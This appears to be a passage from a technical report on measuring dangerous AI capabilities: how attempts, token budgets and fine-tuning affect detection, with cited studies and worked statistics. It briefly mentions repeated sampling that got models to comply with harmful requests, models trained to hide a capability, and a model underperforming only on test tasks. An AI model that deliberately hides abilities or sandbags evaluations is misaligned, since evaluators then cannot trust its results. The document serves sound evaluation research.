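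Real suites have many levels of difficulty instead of two, and their curves often follow a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia language models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and researchers' repeated attempts to get well-known commercial and open models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each task, the chance of no success fell exponentially as attempts increased, as the simple formula predicts. For most models, however, the average of this chance across tasks fell much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b.

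Schaeffer and colleagues trace the difference to tasks with very low success rates. Repeated attempts quickly solve the easy tasks, so the remaining failures come increasingly from tasks that are nearly impossible. Schaeffer et al. prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

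The case b = 1 is easy to work out. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

With an average success rate of 50%, coverage reaches 95% at 19 attempts and 99% at 99 attempts, whereas the simple formula predicts 5 and 7. Cutting failures to a tenth takes 10^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is 10 times as many when b is 1 and 100 times when b is 0.5.

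Llama 3 8B was an exception. It complied with every harmful request within the attempts allowed, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline in failures, which fell faster than any power law.

When b is small, the average number of attempts needed for a first success is also a poor measure of effort. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show that this average is infinite when b is below 1, which they describe as the common case. A task with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, and an unlimited pool contains enough tasks with tiny success rates to make the overall average infinite. In a finite suite the average may be finite, but the few hardest tasks dominate it.

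The same work suggests that evaluators who want to know how many tasks a model can solve should give it one attempt at every task, set aside the tasks it solves, and repeat with the rest. Meir and colleagues prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts solves more tasks on average for the same total number of attempts. An evaluator who instead keeps trying each task until the model solves it may spend the whole budget on one hard task.

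### Correlated attempts and impossible tasks

The simple formula also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that runs launched together may not be, since they can share faulty infrastructure or the model's settings can make it produce nearly the same output each time. Suppose that a broken tool makes every attempt fail in half of all sessions, and that the model otherwise succeeds on 10% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 59 attempts is then 50% if they all run in one session and 95% if each runs in its own. Spreading attempts over separate sessions is an easy precaution, and Zhao uses pairs of runs from different batches for the same reason.

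It is hard to tell from results alone whether attempts are correlated. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's repeated runs. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Correlated runs would produce this pattern, but so would differences in difficulty that the analysis did not account for. If an agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, its runs will agree most of the time even if they are independent.

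Bay and Yearick separated the two explanations by using five independent sessions of 256 attempts at each of the 500 mathematics problems. Differences in difficulty produced a correlation between attempts of about 0.40, and the correlation that remained within a problem was about 0.0007. For estimating a success rate, n attempts with correlation ρ are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.0007, 256 attempts at a problem are equivalent to about 217 independent attempts. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts would be equivalent to about ten.

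That result is reassuring for evaluators who repeatedly put the same question to the same model. But it comes from one small model that answered mathematics questions without tools. Zhao's caution still seems right for agents that work for hours on shared servers, because they have more ways to fail together.

If a model has no chance of solving a tenth of the tasks, coverage approaches 90% but never passes it, so no number of attempts gives 95% coverage. The upper limit of ISO's curve, H, is then below 0.95. This happens in practice, at least over the numbers of attempts that anyone has tested. In public data that Singh and Singh analysed, Llama-3-70B made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 programming problems and never solved 87 of them, so its coverage was 38%.

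Nobody can tell how many of the 87 are impossible, because a task with a success rate of one in a million would usually also have no recorded successes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that N attempts can't resolve success rates between 0 and about 1/N, and the unresolved tasks determine the far end of the curve.

### Longer attempts

An evaluator can get a curve over tokens from a single set of long runs. For each run, they record how many tokens the model used before it first solved the task. For any smaller budget, they count the runs that succeeded within it. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way.

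A curve of first successes can never fall, even if a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The curve may also be too low at small budgets. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), commenting on the forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that such curves from METR probably understate what agents could do at a given cost, because they show the results of runs cut short. An agent set up to work within 1 million tokens might do better than one set up to use 50 million but stopped at 1 million.

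The clearest evidence that long attempts matter for dangerous capabilities comes from cybersecurity. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular each ran models from before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private hacking tasks, with unusually large budgets. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps of the agent's loop). Both used software to condense the history of each attempt because it was too long to fit in a model's working memory.

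In UK AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models succeeded at about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

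Individual runs were not very expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. The cost adds up because an evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

Irregular also proposed choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high for small budgets, which produce few successes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants successes cheaply, but less suitable for detection, where one late and expensive success may be what matters.

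UK AISI reports three limits to the study. It covered only cybersecurity tasks. The two organisations couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the surrounding software. There were enough runs to show that success rose with the budget, but too few to measure the success rates precisely. UK AISI also mentions METR results suggesting that the trend may not hold for all software tasks.

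Later work supports that last caution. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether each curve had levelled off by comparing the success rate at the token limit with the rate at half the limit. They called growth weak if it was less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, nearly doubling the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points.

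A curve that levels off may still reflect the procedure more than the model. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave three similar answers in a row, and on several benchmarks most unsuccessful runs ended this way, well before the tokens ran out. A different scaffold might have kept the search going.

Long runs can also blur the distinction between attempts and tokens, because a single run may contain many attempts. In these experiments a model could submit up to 999 answers within one run, and in some runs it learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Each submission depends on the ones before it, so the independent-attempt formula doesn't apply within a run. The evaluator should treat the whole run as one attempt and report how many submissions it allowed and what feedback the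 model received.

Even 100 million tokens may be too few for the hardest tasks. On two simulated computer networks, UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. When UK AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on these networks, the model was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. In the data McFadyen and colleagues used, a newer version of the model did level off on the larger network, after completing most but not all of the steps.

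UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) offers an explanation for why curves over tokens keep rising. The institute found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. This minimum grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. Agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute and millions for hour-long tasks, and they would need billions for week-long tasks. Each increase in the token budget therefore brings more tasks within reach. On MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models had not.

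With a minimum of this kind, extra attempts can't make up for attempts that are too short. UK AISI estimates that the larger of its simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For an agent that needs 30 million tokens, p(L) is zero at 10 million, so even a thousand attempts at that length will all fail.

Some evaluators set a low token limit on purpose. UK AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens when estimating how long a task models can complete, because without it the models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The limit makes it possible to compare models and track progress between them, but it greatly understates what they can do. The length of hacking task that a frontier model completes 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. A result at the lower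 limit would therefore be a bad basis for claiming that a model can't do something.

### Forecasting beyond the tested budget

Large budgets are expensive, so evaluators want to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones. For attempts, they have usually fitted a straight line to coverage on logarithmic scales and extended it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the fitted points depend on one another and differ in precision. They add that a power law may hold only at values of k that the evaluator hasn't reached, if it holds at all. In their tests, some of the extended lines gave predicted coverage above 100%.

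They propose instead to model how success rates vary between tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family with two parameters, α and β, which can place many tasks near 0, near 1 or in between. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. The predicted failure rate after k attempts is then

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. They also direct more of the attempts to the hardest tasks, because it is the hard tasks that determine coverage at large k.

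Kazdan and colleagues tested this on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests that already had 10,000 recorded attempts per task. They used much smaller samples to forecast results for up to 1,000 attempts, and their forecasts were generally the closest to the true values. The method assumes fresh, independent attempts with a fixed success rate above zero, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures. It also assumes that the beta distribution fits, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast could settle on the wrong value even with unlimited data.

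Singh and Singh show how much depends on that last assumption. If an evaluator makes one attempt at each of a very large number of tasks and half succeed, every task might have a success rate of 50%, or half the tasks might be certain successes and half impossible. The results would look the same, but with unlimited attempts coverage would approach 100% in the first case and stay at 50% in the second. Adding more tasks wouldn't help the evaluator tell the two cases apart, but a second attempt at each task would.

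More generally, with n attempts per task, the distribution of success counts determines the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n across tasks. Coverage at k attempts depends on the averages up to p^k. If k is greater than n, some of these averages are missing, so different sets of tasks can produce identical results up to n attempts and different coverage beyond that. The first n averages determine the rest only in special cases.

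(The theorem is about a pool of interchangeable tasks. On a fixed list, each task has its own success rate, and its results do bear on that rate. But 16 attempts are a poor way to measure a rate of one in a thousand.)

To see how wide the uncertainty is in practice, Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per task. They calculated which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be compatible with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per task, assuming so many tasks that chance variation between them no longer mattered:

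| Tasks and model | Failure at 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

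With 16 attempts, the top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom for the programming problems and more than 2,600 times the bottom for the larger model on MATH. The ranges at 64 attempts are much narrower, which suggests that a moderate number of attempts can sometimes support a long extrapolation. But real evaluations have a hundred or so tasks rather than an unlimited number, so chance variation widens the ranges. Singh and Singh also found no simple summary of task difficulty that predicts whether the range will be narrow.

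They checked the beta model on the same four cases, fitting it to 64 attempts per task. Its predicted failure rate was 6% to 43% too high for three of them and about 200 times too low for the school mathematics problems. The language model solved all but one of those problems more than 20% of the time, and it solved the exception 13 times in 10,000. A smooth distribution fitted to the other 126 problems assigns almost no probability to such an outlier. A safety evaluator could care most about that kind of task, so a good forecast of average coverage is not enough.

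Forecasting is even less developed for tokens. UK AISI lists predicting performance at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones as an open question that it is working on. Extending the straight line from the hacking tasks doesn't work, because the line eventually passes 100%. In an illustration from UK AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A straight line through those two points, with tokens on a log scale, reaches 95% at roughly 200 billion tokens, thousands of times beyond the tested range, and exceeds 100% soon afterwards.

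METR (2026) identifies a related difficulty with reducing such a curve to one number. The score at the plateau is undefined if the curve never levels off, and the spending needed to reach a chosen score is finite only if the model can reach it. The effort for 95% detection has the second problem. If detection doesn't reach 95% within the tested budget, the evaluator doesn't know whether more spending would achieve it or no amount would.

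### Budgets for which a curve can be quoted

An evaluator can quote a measured curve only up to the number of attempts made per task and the longest attempt length tested. These limits apply together, so one who has made 1,000 attempts of 1 million tokens and five of 50 million has not measured what 1,000 attempts of 50 million would find. The curve also applies only to the procedure used to measure it. Singh and Singh call the success rate "operational", meaning that a different prompt, token limit or scoring method changes what is measured.

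Coverage won't fall beyond n attempts, and Singh and Singh derive a limit on how far it can rise. If a share q of tasks remains unsolved after n attempts, the share after k attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q. With 20% unsolved after 16 attempts, coverage at 160 attempts could be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. That range uses only the share of unsolved tasks. The full distribution of success counts can narrow it without a model of task difficulty, as in the table of compatible ranges, but with a limited number of tasks the evaluator must also allow for chance variation. A single predicted figure usually depends on a model of task difficulty. Singh and Singh recommend reporting such forecasts separately from direct estimates and compatible ranges, along with the model used and how well it has predicted results it was not fitted to. If a curve over tokens is still rising at the token limit,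 the last score is a lower bound on what the AI can do with more tokens.

Many published evaluations don't include enough information for readers to apply even these rules. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on the five public benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't give the number of independent attempts per task.

A detection limit at a stated budget needs no extrapolation, because it describes only the procedure the evaluator ran. But the limit may be disappointingly high. Five attempts of 50 million tokens are a generous budget by current standards, but they give a 95% chance of at least one success only if the model's success rate per attempt at that length is at least about 45%. The 299 attempts needed for a limit of 1% would cost about $3,000 per task at UK AISI's average of $10 per run.

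## Estimating the curve over fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs. If training raises a model's success rate from 1% to 45% per attempt, five attempts give about the same 95% chance of at least one success as 299 attempts did before. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompting does not. *The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation methods on models trained to hide a capability, and on its coding task only fine-tuning brought the capability out.

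An evaluator can estimate a curve over training by fine-tuning copies of the model by increasing amounts, testing each copy, and recording how often the result is positive. Because fine-tuning changes the model, "detected" here means only that the model can do the task after that amount of training.

The room for improvement varies between tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the scores of models that have only been through pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, with the high scores that further-trained models reach for the same computing power. The pretrained models were close to those scores on a test of knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics problems and on following instructions. An evaluation without fine-tuning could therefore be nearly right about one ability and badly wrong about another.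 The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was ability that the pretrained models already had.

### Units of training

The number of training examples is the easiest measure of a training budget to report, but it counts a one-word answer the same as a long worked solution. The number of tokens reflects this difference in length. The number of steps (updates to the model, each calculated from a batch of examples) depends heavily on batch size. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on chess games and measured how much training they needed to learn to respond to check. In runs of at least 25 steps, cutting the batch size to a quarter raised the number of steps needed 4.3- to 6.6-fold but the number of tokens only 1.1- to 1.65-fold.

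Tokens are therefore better than steps for comparing runs. At very small budgets, the token count still depends on the batch size: runs that finished within ten steps needed 6% to 58% fewer tokens with the smaller batches. If training repeats the same data, the evaluator should also report how many of the tokens were distinct.

A budget can also limit how much of the model changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that trained only a small, randomly chosen subset of a model's parameters (weights). Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. This pattern held across tasks, model families and model sizes. A parameter count is only part of the budget, so the evaluator must also say how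 much data the training used.

The most direct measure would be how many bits of information training has added to the model. An evaluator can calculate this only after the run, so it can help interpret a positive result but can't serve as a budget fixed in advance.

### From average performance to a probability of detection

*Quantifying Elicitation* also found that a logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The vertical axis shows performance, so this is not a detection curve, although it looks like one. A height of 50% means that training closed half the gap, which could happen whether every run in a study revealed the capability or none did.

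To estimate a detection curve, the evaluator needs a cutoff score, chosen beforehand, and repeated training runs at each budget. Each run should use a fresh selection of trained parameters, training examples and random settings. The probability of detection at a given budget is the chance that a run reaches the cutoff.

Suppose a model scores 20% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, and the cutoff is 55%. The table shows the probability of detection if scores vary between runs according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 or 15 percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

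| Average share of gap recovered | Average score | Detection, small spread | Detection, large spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 75% | 65% | 98% | 75% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% | 93% |

Recovering 95% of the gap on average isn't quite enough for 95% detection with the large spread, but recovering 75% is more than enough with the small one. An average curve therefore can't give a detection limit without the spread between runs. Measuring that spread takes many training runs. By the sample sizes that laboratories use, an evaluator would need 60 positives in 60 runs at one budget to claim a detection probability of at least 95%.

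The choice of test matters as much as the cutoff. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had removed nearly all documents about the programming language Rust, then continued its training on unfiltered text. After 9.4 million tokens of this further training, the model had closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms between it and a model trained on unfiltered text from the start. But the share of its Rust programs that compiled rose only from 18% to 20% after 126 million tokens, and to 37% after 500 million, when the unfiltered model was at 41%. A vocabulary test would have given a positive result long before the model could write noticeably better programs.

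More fine-tuning can lower a model's score. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse at answering questions from memory than models fine-tuned on fewer. Restoring some of the most heavily changed parameters to their original values improved performance. An evaluator who tests only the end of the longest run may miss an ability that was visible earlier. They can instead test the model at several points during training and use the best one, as long as they choose that point with one set of questions and score it with another.

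### Elicitation or teaching

A more serious problem is that fine-tuning can create the capability it was meant to reveal. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with more training data. The paper proposes telling them apart by how much each model had to learn to improve.

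Their measure, excess description length, uses the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. If that probability is p, the answer costs −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and an answer with a probability of one quarter costs 2. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before the model trains on an example, record the cost of its correct answer.
2. Train on that example and go on to the next, adding up the costs until the model has seen all n examples once.
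3. Finish the training, which may include further passes over the same examples, and measure the final model's average cost per answer on new examples.
4. Multiply that average by n and subtract it from the total.

In symbols,

EDL = Σ (cost of answer i before training on it) − n · (average cost on new examples).

Donoway and colleagues explain the total in step 2 as the length of a message. Alice wants Bob to have her trained model. Bob has the same starting model, questions and training procedure, but not the answers. Alice sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the current model's predictions, and both update their copies of the model after each one. Answers the model already predicts well take few bits to send. Step 4 subtracts the bits that even the final model would need to encode n new answers. The remainder is the information that the model has absorbed from the training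 data and can use on new examples.

Suppose two hypothetical models take a test with four answer choices. Both start by guessing, which takes 2 bits per answer, and after 1,000 training examples both need only 0.1 bits per answer on new questions. The first model makes all of its improvement after one example, so its total is 2 + 999 × 0.1 = 101.9 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits leaves 1.9. The second improves steadily over the whole run and averages 1.05 bits per answer, so its total is 1,050 bits, and subtracting 100 leaves 950. Although the two models have identical scores before and after training, the second absorbed 500 times as much information.

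One example can be enough if fine-tuning only has to select which of the model's existing abilities to use. Suppose the model has eight equally likely ways of answering, and each gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer then takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the right way to answer all later questions.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example elicited a large part of what the model could do. The paper also varied the models' prior knowledge to check that it caused the difference. Donoway and colleagues preview results in which teaching a model multiplication beforehand turned a task it would have had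 to learn into one that needed only elicitation, and reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

The way the measure changes with dataset size also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, the information absorbed per example falls from the start, because the first few examples produce most of the effect. In teaching, it may rise first. Donoway and colleagues show why with a task made up of K separate concepts, each of which the model learns from the first example of it. Early examples help little on new questions, because most of those questions concern other concepts. The information absorbed per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples and then falls. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at about 179 examples, so an evaluator whose smallest dataset has 500 would see only the fall and might mistake teaching for elicitation.

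Loss can also fall early because the model is learning the expected answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The result depends on the training procedure too. A learning rate that is too low keeps the early loss high and can make a hidden ability look like one the model had to learn. Because the measure is an average over all questions, a skill learned in training that lowers the loss by 2 bits on 1% of them lowers the average by only 0.02 bits, although that 1% may contain the dangerous part of the test.

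No single number of bits separates elicitation from teaching on every task. The analysis also covers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on correct answers, but not reinforcement learning, in which it trains on rewards for its own attempts. An evaluator who gets a positive result on a new task therefore needs something to compare it with.

### A control task as the blank

For fine-tuning, the blank should be a task that the model can't yet do but could learn. The rate of positives on this task shows how often the training budget is enough to create an ability.

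Random answers don't serve this purpose. Donoway and colleagues show that they give an expected excess description length of zero, since a model can memorise them but can't use them to predict the answers to new questions. A control with random answers will therefore give negative results at any budget. It can reveal test answers that leaked into the training data, but not that the training taught a skill.

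Marosi and Antal used a more suitable control, although they were studying whether developers can keep a model from learning a capability by withholding data. They trained models on records of chess games but gave them no training signal for predicting moves made in reply to check, though those moves stayed in the text. At various checkpoints (saved stages of training), they restored the signal and counted how many tokens it took for the model to put 60% of its probability on legal moves when in check.

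These tests used models of 9.7 million to 431 million parameters. Starting from the most advanced checkpoints, the models needed 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a model of the same size needed to learn the skill from scratch.

For the control, Marosi and Antal scrambled the replies to check, always replacing a given move with the same other move. The scrambled rule was as regular as the real one, and models trained from scratch needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either, within a factor of 1.06. But the same six checkpoints, from models with 9.7 million and 64 million parameters, needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Much of their speed in learning to respond to check was therefore specific to real chess rather than due to a general ability to learn quickly.

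A larger experiment gave a similar result. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for the names of countries' capitals from two 7-billion-parameter models, then restored it. From the last checkpoint, the models needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens required from scratch. As a control, one model was also trained on capitals reassigned to the wrong countries, which took 12 times as many tokens as the real ones. The reassigned capitals were harder by a factor of 1.3 even from scratch, so the model's earlier training accounts for a factor of between nine and ten.

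The same experiment shows why detection should be expressed as a probability. Starting from an earlier checkpoint, one model needed 254 million tokens to reach the required score and the other needed 363 million. A budget of 300 million tokens would have given one positive and one negative result, although the models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

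It is hard to say whether these models "had" the skill before the signal returned. When a player in check had at least two legal replies, the 64-million-parameter chess model at that point ranked the move actually played highest among them 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a model with full training and 30% by chance. But it also put about half its probability on illegal moves that left the king in check. The first million tokens of renewed training shifted much of that probability to legal moves without changing how the model ranked them. The renewed training mostly completed a skill the model had already partly learned from the rest of the games.

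A low score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much training a model needs to acquire a skill. Marosi and Antal trained models on written descriptions of molecules but withheld the training signal for the symbol that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 after two training steps with the signal restored. In pairs of models that both scored near the bottom, the higher-scoring model learned faster only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

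### The largest budget that still detects

A control lets the evaluator set a maximum training budget. Let POD₀(B) be the probability that the control gives a positive result at a budget of B tokens. This corresponds to the false-positive rate of a laboratory test, except that it rises with the budget. If the evaluator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the maximum budget is the largest B for which POD₀(B) is at most 5%. Above that budget, a positive result may mean only that the training taught the model the skill.

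The figures for the 9.7-million-parameter chess model illustrate this. The token counts below follow from the relative costs that Marosi and Antal report, and exclude 50 preparatory steps that included no training on replies to check.

| Earlier training at the checkpoint | Tokens to learn the real rule | Tokens to learn the scrambled rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million tokens | 28 million | 45 million | 1.6 |
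| 145 million tokens | 13 million | 31 million | 2.5 |
| 619 million tokens | 0.9 million | 12 million | 12.7 |

At the last checkpoint, a budget of 5 million tokens looks safe because it is more than enough for the real rule and well short of what the scrambled rule needs. A budget of 12 million, the control's average, would be too large because roughly half the control runs would succeed.

The exact limits depend on how much runs vary, and these averages come from only two runs each. Suppose, for illustration, that the tokens needed follow a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5. From the last checkpoint, 95% of runs would learn the real rule within 1.8 million tokens, and 5% would learn the scrambled rule within 6.1 million. Any budget between those figures would detect the skill at least 95% of the time and give false positives at most 5% of the time.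 From the earliest checkpoint, 95% of runs would learn the real rule within 55 million tokens, but 5% would learn the scrambled rule within only 23 million. No budget would meet both requirements, so the evaluator would have to accept more misses or more false positives, or report that fine-tuning can't settle the question.

To confirm a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the evaluator would need about 60 control runs with no positives, in addition to the runs that measure detection.

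An evaluator also can't reuse one model's maximum budget for the next. As the chess model improved generally, the tokens it needed to learn the unfamiliar scrambled rule fell from 45 million to 12 million, about a tenth of what the rule took from scratch. A budget of 20 million tokens would have been too small for the early model in most runs, but ample for the later one.

A scrambled task may be a poor stand-in for a new skill. The chess model already favoured the real replies, so fine-tuning had to undo that preference before the model could learn the scrambled ones. A skill that was new to the model but didn't conflict with its earlier training might take fewer tokens to teach, and the maximum budget would then be too high. An evaluator could guard against this by using several controls, such as an invented notation or a made-up set of facts, and adopting the lowest resulting limit. Matching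 the difficulty of the controls is another problem. Marosi and Antal could train models from scratch to check that the two rules were equally hard, but an evaluator of a large commercial model would have to check on smaller models and assume that the match still held.

Restricting which parameters can change may separate the real task from the control more clearly. Marosi and Antal repeated some chess runs while training only one block of the network or a small set of added parameters. Within the tokens allowed, the model learned the real rule but not the scrambled one in 36 of 64 such cases, both rules in 19, and neither in 9. The restrictions also slowed learning of the real rule, so an evaluator who adopted them would have to remeasure the probability of detection.

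### Training that leaves out the skill

If the training data contain nothing about the skill, the training can't teach it directly. Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to respond to check and trained the skill out of them. Further chess training with no signal for replies to check restored most of the skill within 12 steps. The same training barely changed models that had never received that signal. Such a recovery is good evidence that the model had the ability all along.

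A failure to recover is weaker evidence, because the training may not have reached the ability. Redwood Research notes that developers can draw the training and test tasks from different distributions to elicit a skill without teaching it, but that a model might then underperform only on the test tasks. Even a model that isn't holding back may fail to transfer what it learns. When Marosi and Antal trained a chess model on 3,072 replies to checks by knights, which a player can't block, its probability of a legal move in such positions rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, but training on blocks raised it to 89%.

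This separation works better for individual facts than for general rules. Learning the capital of France doesn't reveal the capital of Peru, so if training on some countries improves a model's answers about others, the model probably knew those answers already. But a model that learns a new method of multiplication can apply it to numbers that never appeared in its training. Separate test questions therefore can't rule out that the training taught the method, and the evaluator still needs a control.

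### When cheap teaching is itself the danger

For some decisions, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning elicited a capability or taught it. If someone who wants to misuse the model can fine-tune it, a capability that costs a few hundred dollars to teach may be about as dangerous as one the model already had.

How to interpret a positive result after fine-tuning therefore depends on the claim being tested. The result supports the claim that the model already has a dangerous ability only if the fine-tuning budget was too small to teach a comparable control task. If the claim is instead that someone with a given budget could give the model the ability, a positive result counts even if the training taught the whole skill. The likely misuser's resources then set the maximum budget, rather than the control task.

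The difference matters for negative results too. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 5 million tokens and it still fails. If calibration has shown that this much fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability 95% of the time, the failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. But it is weak evidence of what a misuser could get the model to do with 500 million tokens. Marosi and Antal cite earlier work in which 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained without certain dangerous material, resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, only 0.055% of the amount they had originally trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model that had seen little Rust recovered most of its ability to write programs that compile after further training on 13% of the original amount.

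Better models also need less data to learn a missing skill, as the chess results show, so an evaluator would have to repeat this kind of test for each new model even if the misuser's budget stayed the same. That budget includes access to suitable training data as well as money for computing. An evaluator with a thousand expert-written examples of a dangerous task may be able to teach a model something that a misuser without them could not.

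## Prompts, scaffolds and testing teams as sources of variation

Prompts and scaffolds have no natural unit, so an evaluator might measure them by the hours spent developing them, but extra hours may not improve the results. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a hacking contest in which seven AI agents tried the same 20 challenges. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17, and both agents solved 19 challenges. So did a third entry, an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt for the contest.

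A week later, in a larger contest, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and the off-the-shelf one solved 5. The off-the-shelf agent's software wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The extra hours may also have made the agent more capable in the first contest, but the challenges there were too easy to show a difference. The contests also don't isolate the effect of the scaffolds, because the agents didn't all use the same underlying model.

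### Money, training compute or a fixed setting

An evaluator could convert all elicitation into money or staff hours to compare it easily with a misuser's budget, but the total would no longer indicate how much the work should improve detection. An evaluator who spends $3,000 on attempts can calculate the effect of those attempts from the success rate, while the same sum spent on an engineer might produce a much better scaffold or nothing useful. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* makes the related point that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much each extra unit of engineering effort would improve performance.

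Another option is to convert elicitation into training compute, as in the five- to twentyfold figure that UK AISI cites. An evaluator would measure how scores rise with training compute across a series of models, then find the increase in compute that matches the gain from a scaffold. This puts prompts and tools on one scale. But the evaluator can calculate the figure only after measuring the gain, so can't use it as a budget fixed in advance. The figure also applies only to the models and tasks tested, and two scaffolds with the same compute equivalent may solve different tasks.

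The third option is to treat each prompt or scaffold as one setting of a factor, which ISO defines as something that can vary between two or more levels "within the limits of the specified method", such as which technician does the test. An evaluator would name the permitted scaffolds and prompt families in the written procedure, then measure how much detection varies between them. The result would not cover scaffolds that the procedure leaves out, or show what another month of engineering would achieve. This is acceptable for a detection limit, which only has to describe the procedure as written.

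### The laboratory model

In the formula POD = 1 − exp(−a·x), the sensitivity a may differ between laboratories. Uhlig and Gowik rearrange the formula so that they can add such differences together. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln(1 − POD)) = ln a + ln x.

They then give each laboratory i its own sensitivity and add a term for the conditions in each run j:

ln(−ln(1 − PODᵢⱼ)) = ln aᵢ + ln x + ηᵢⱼ.

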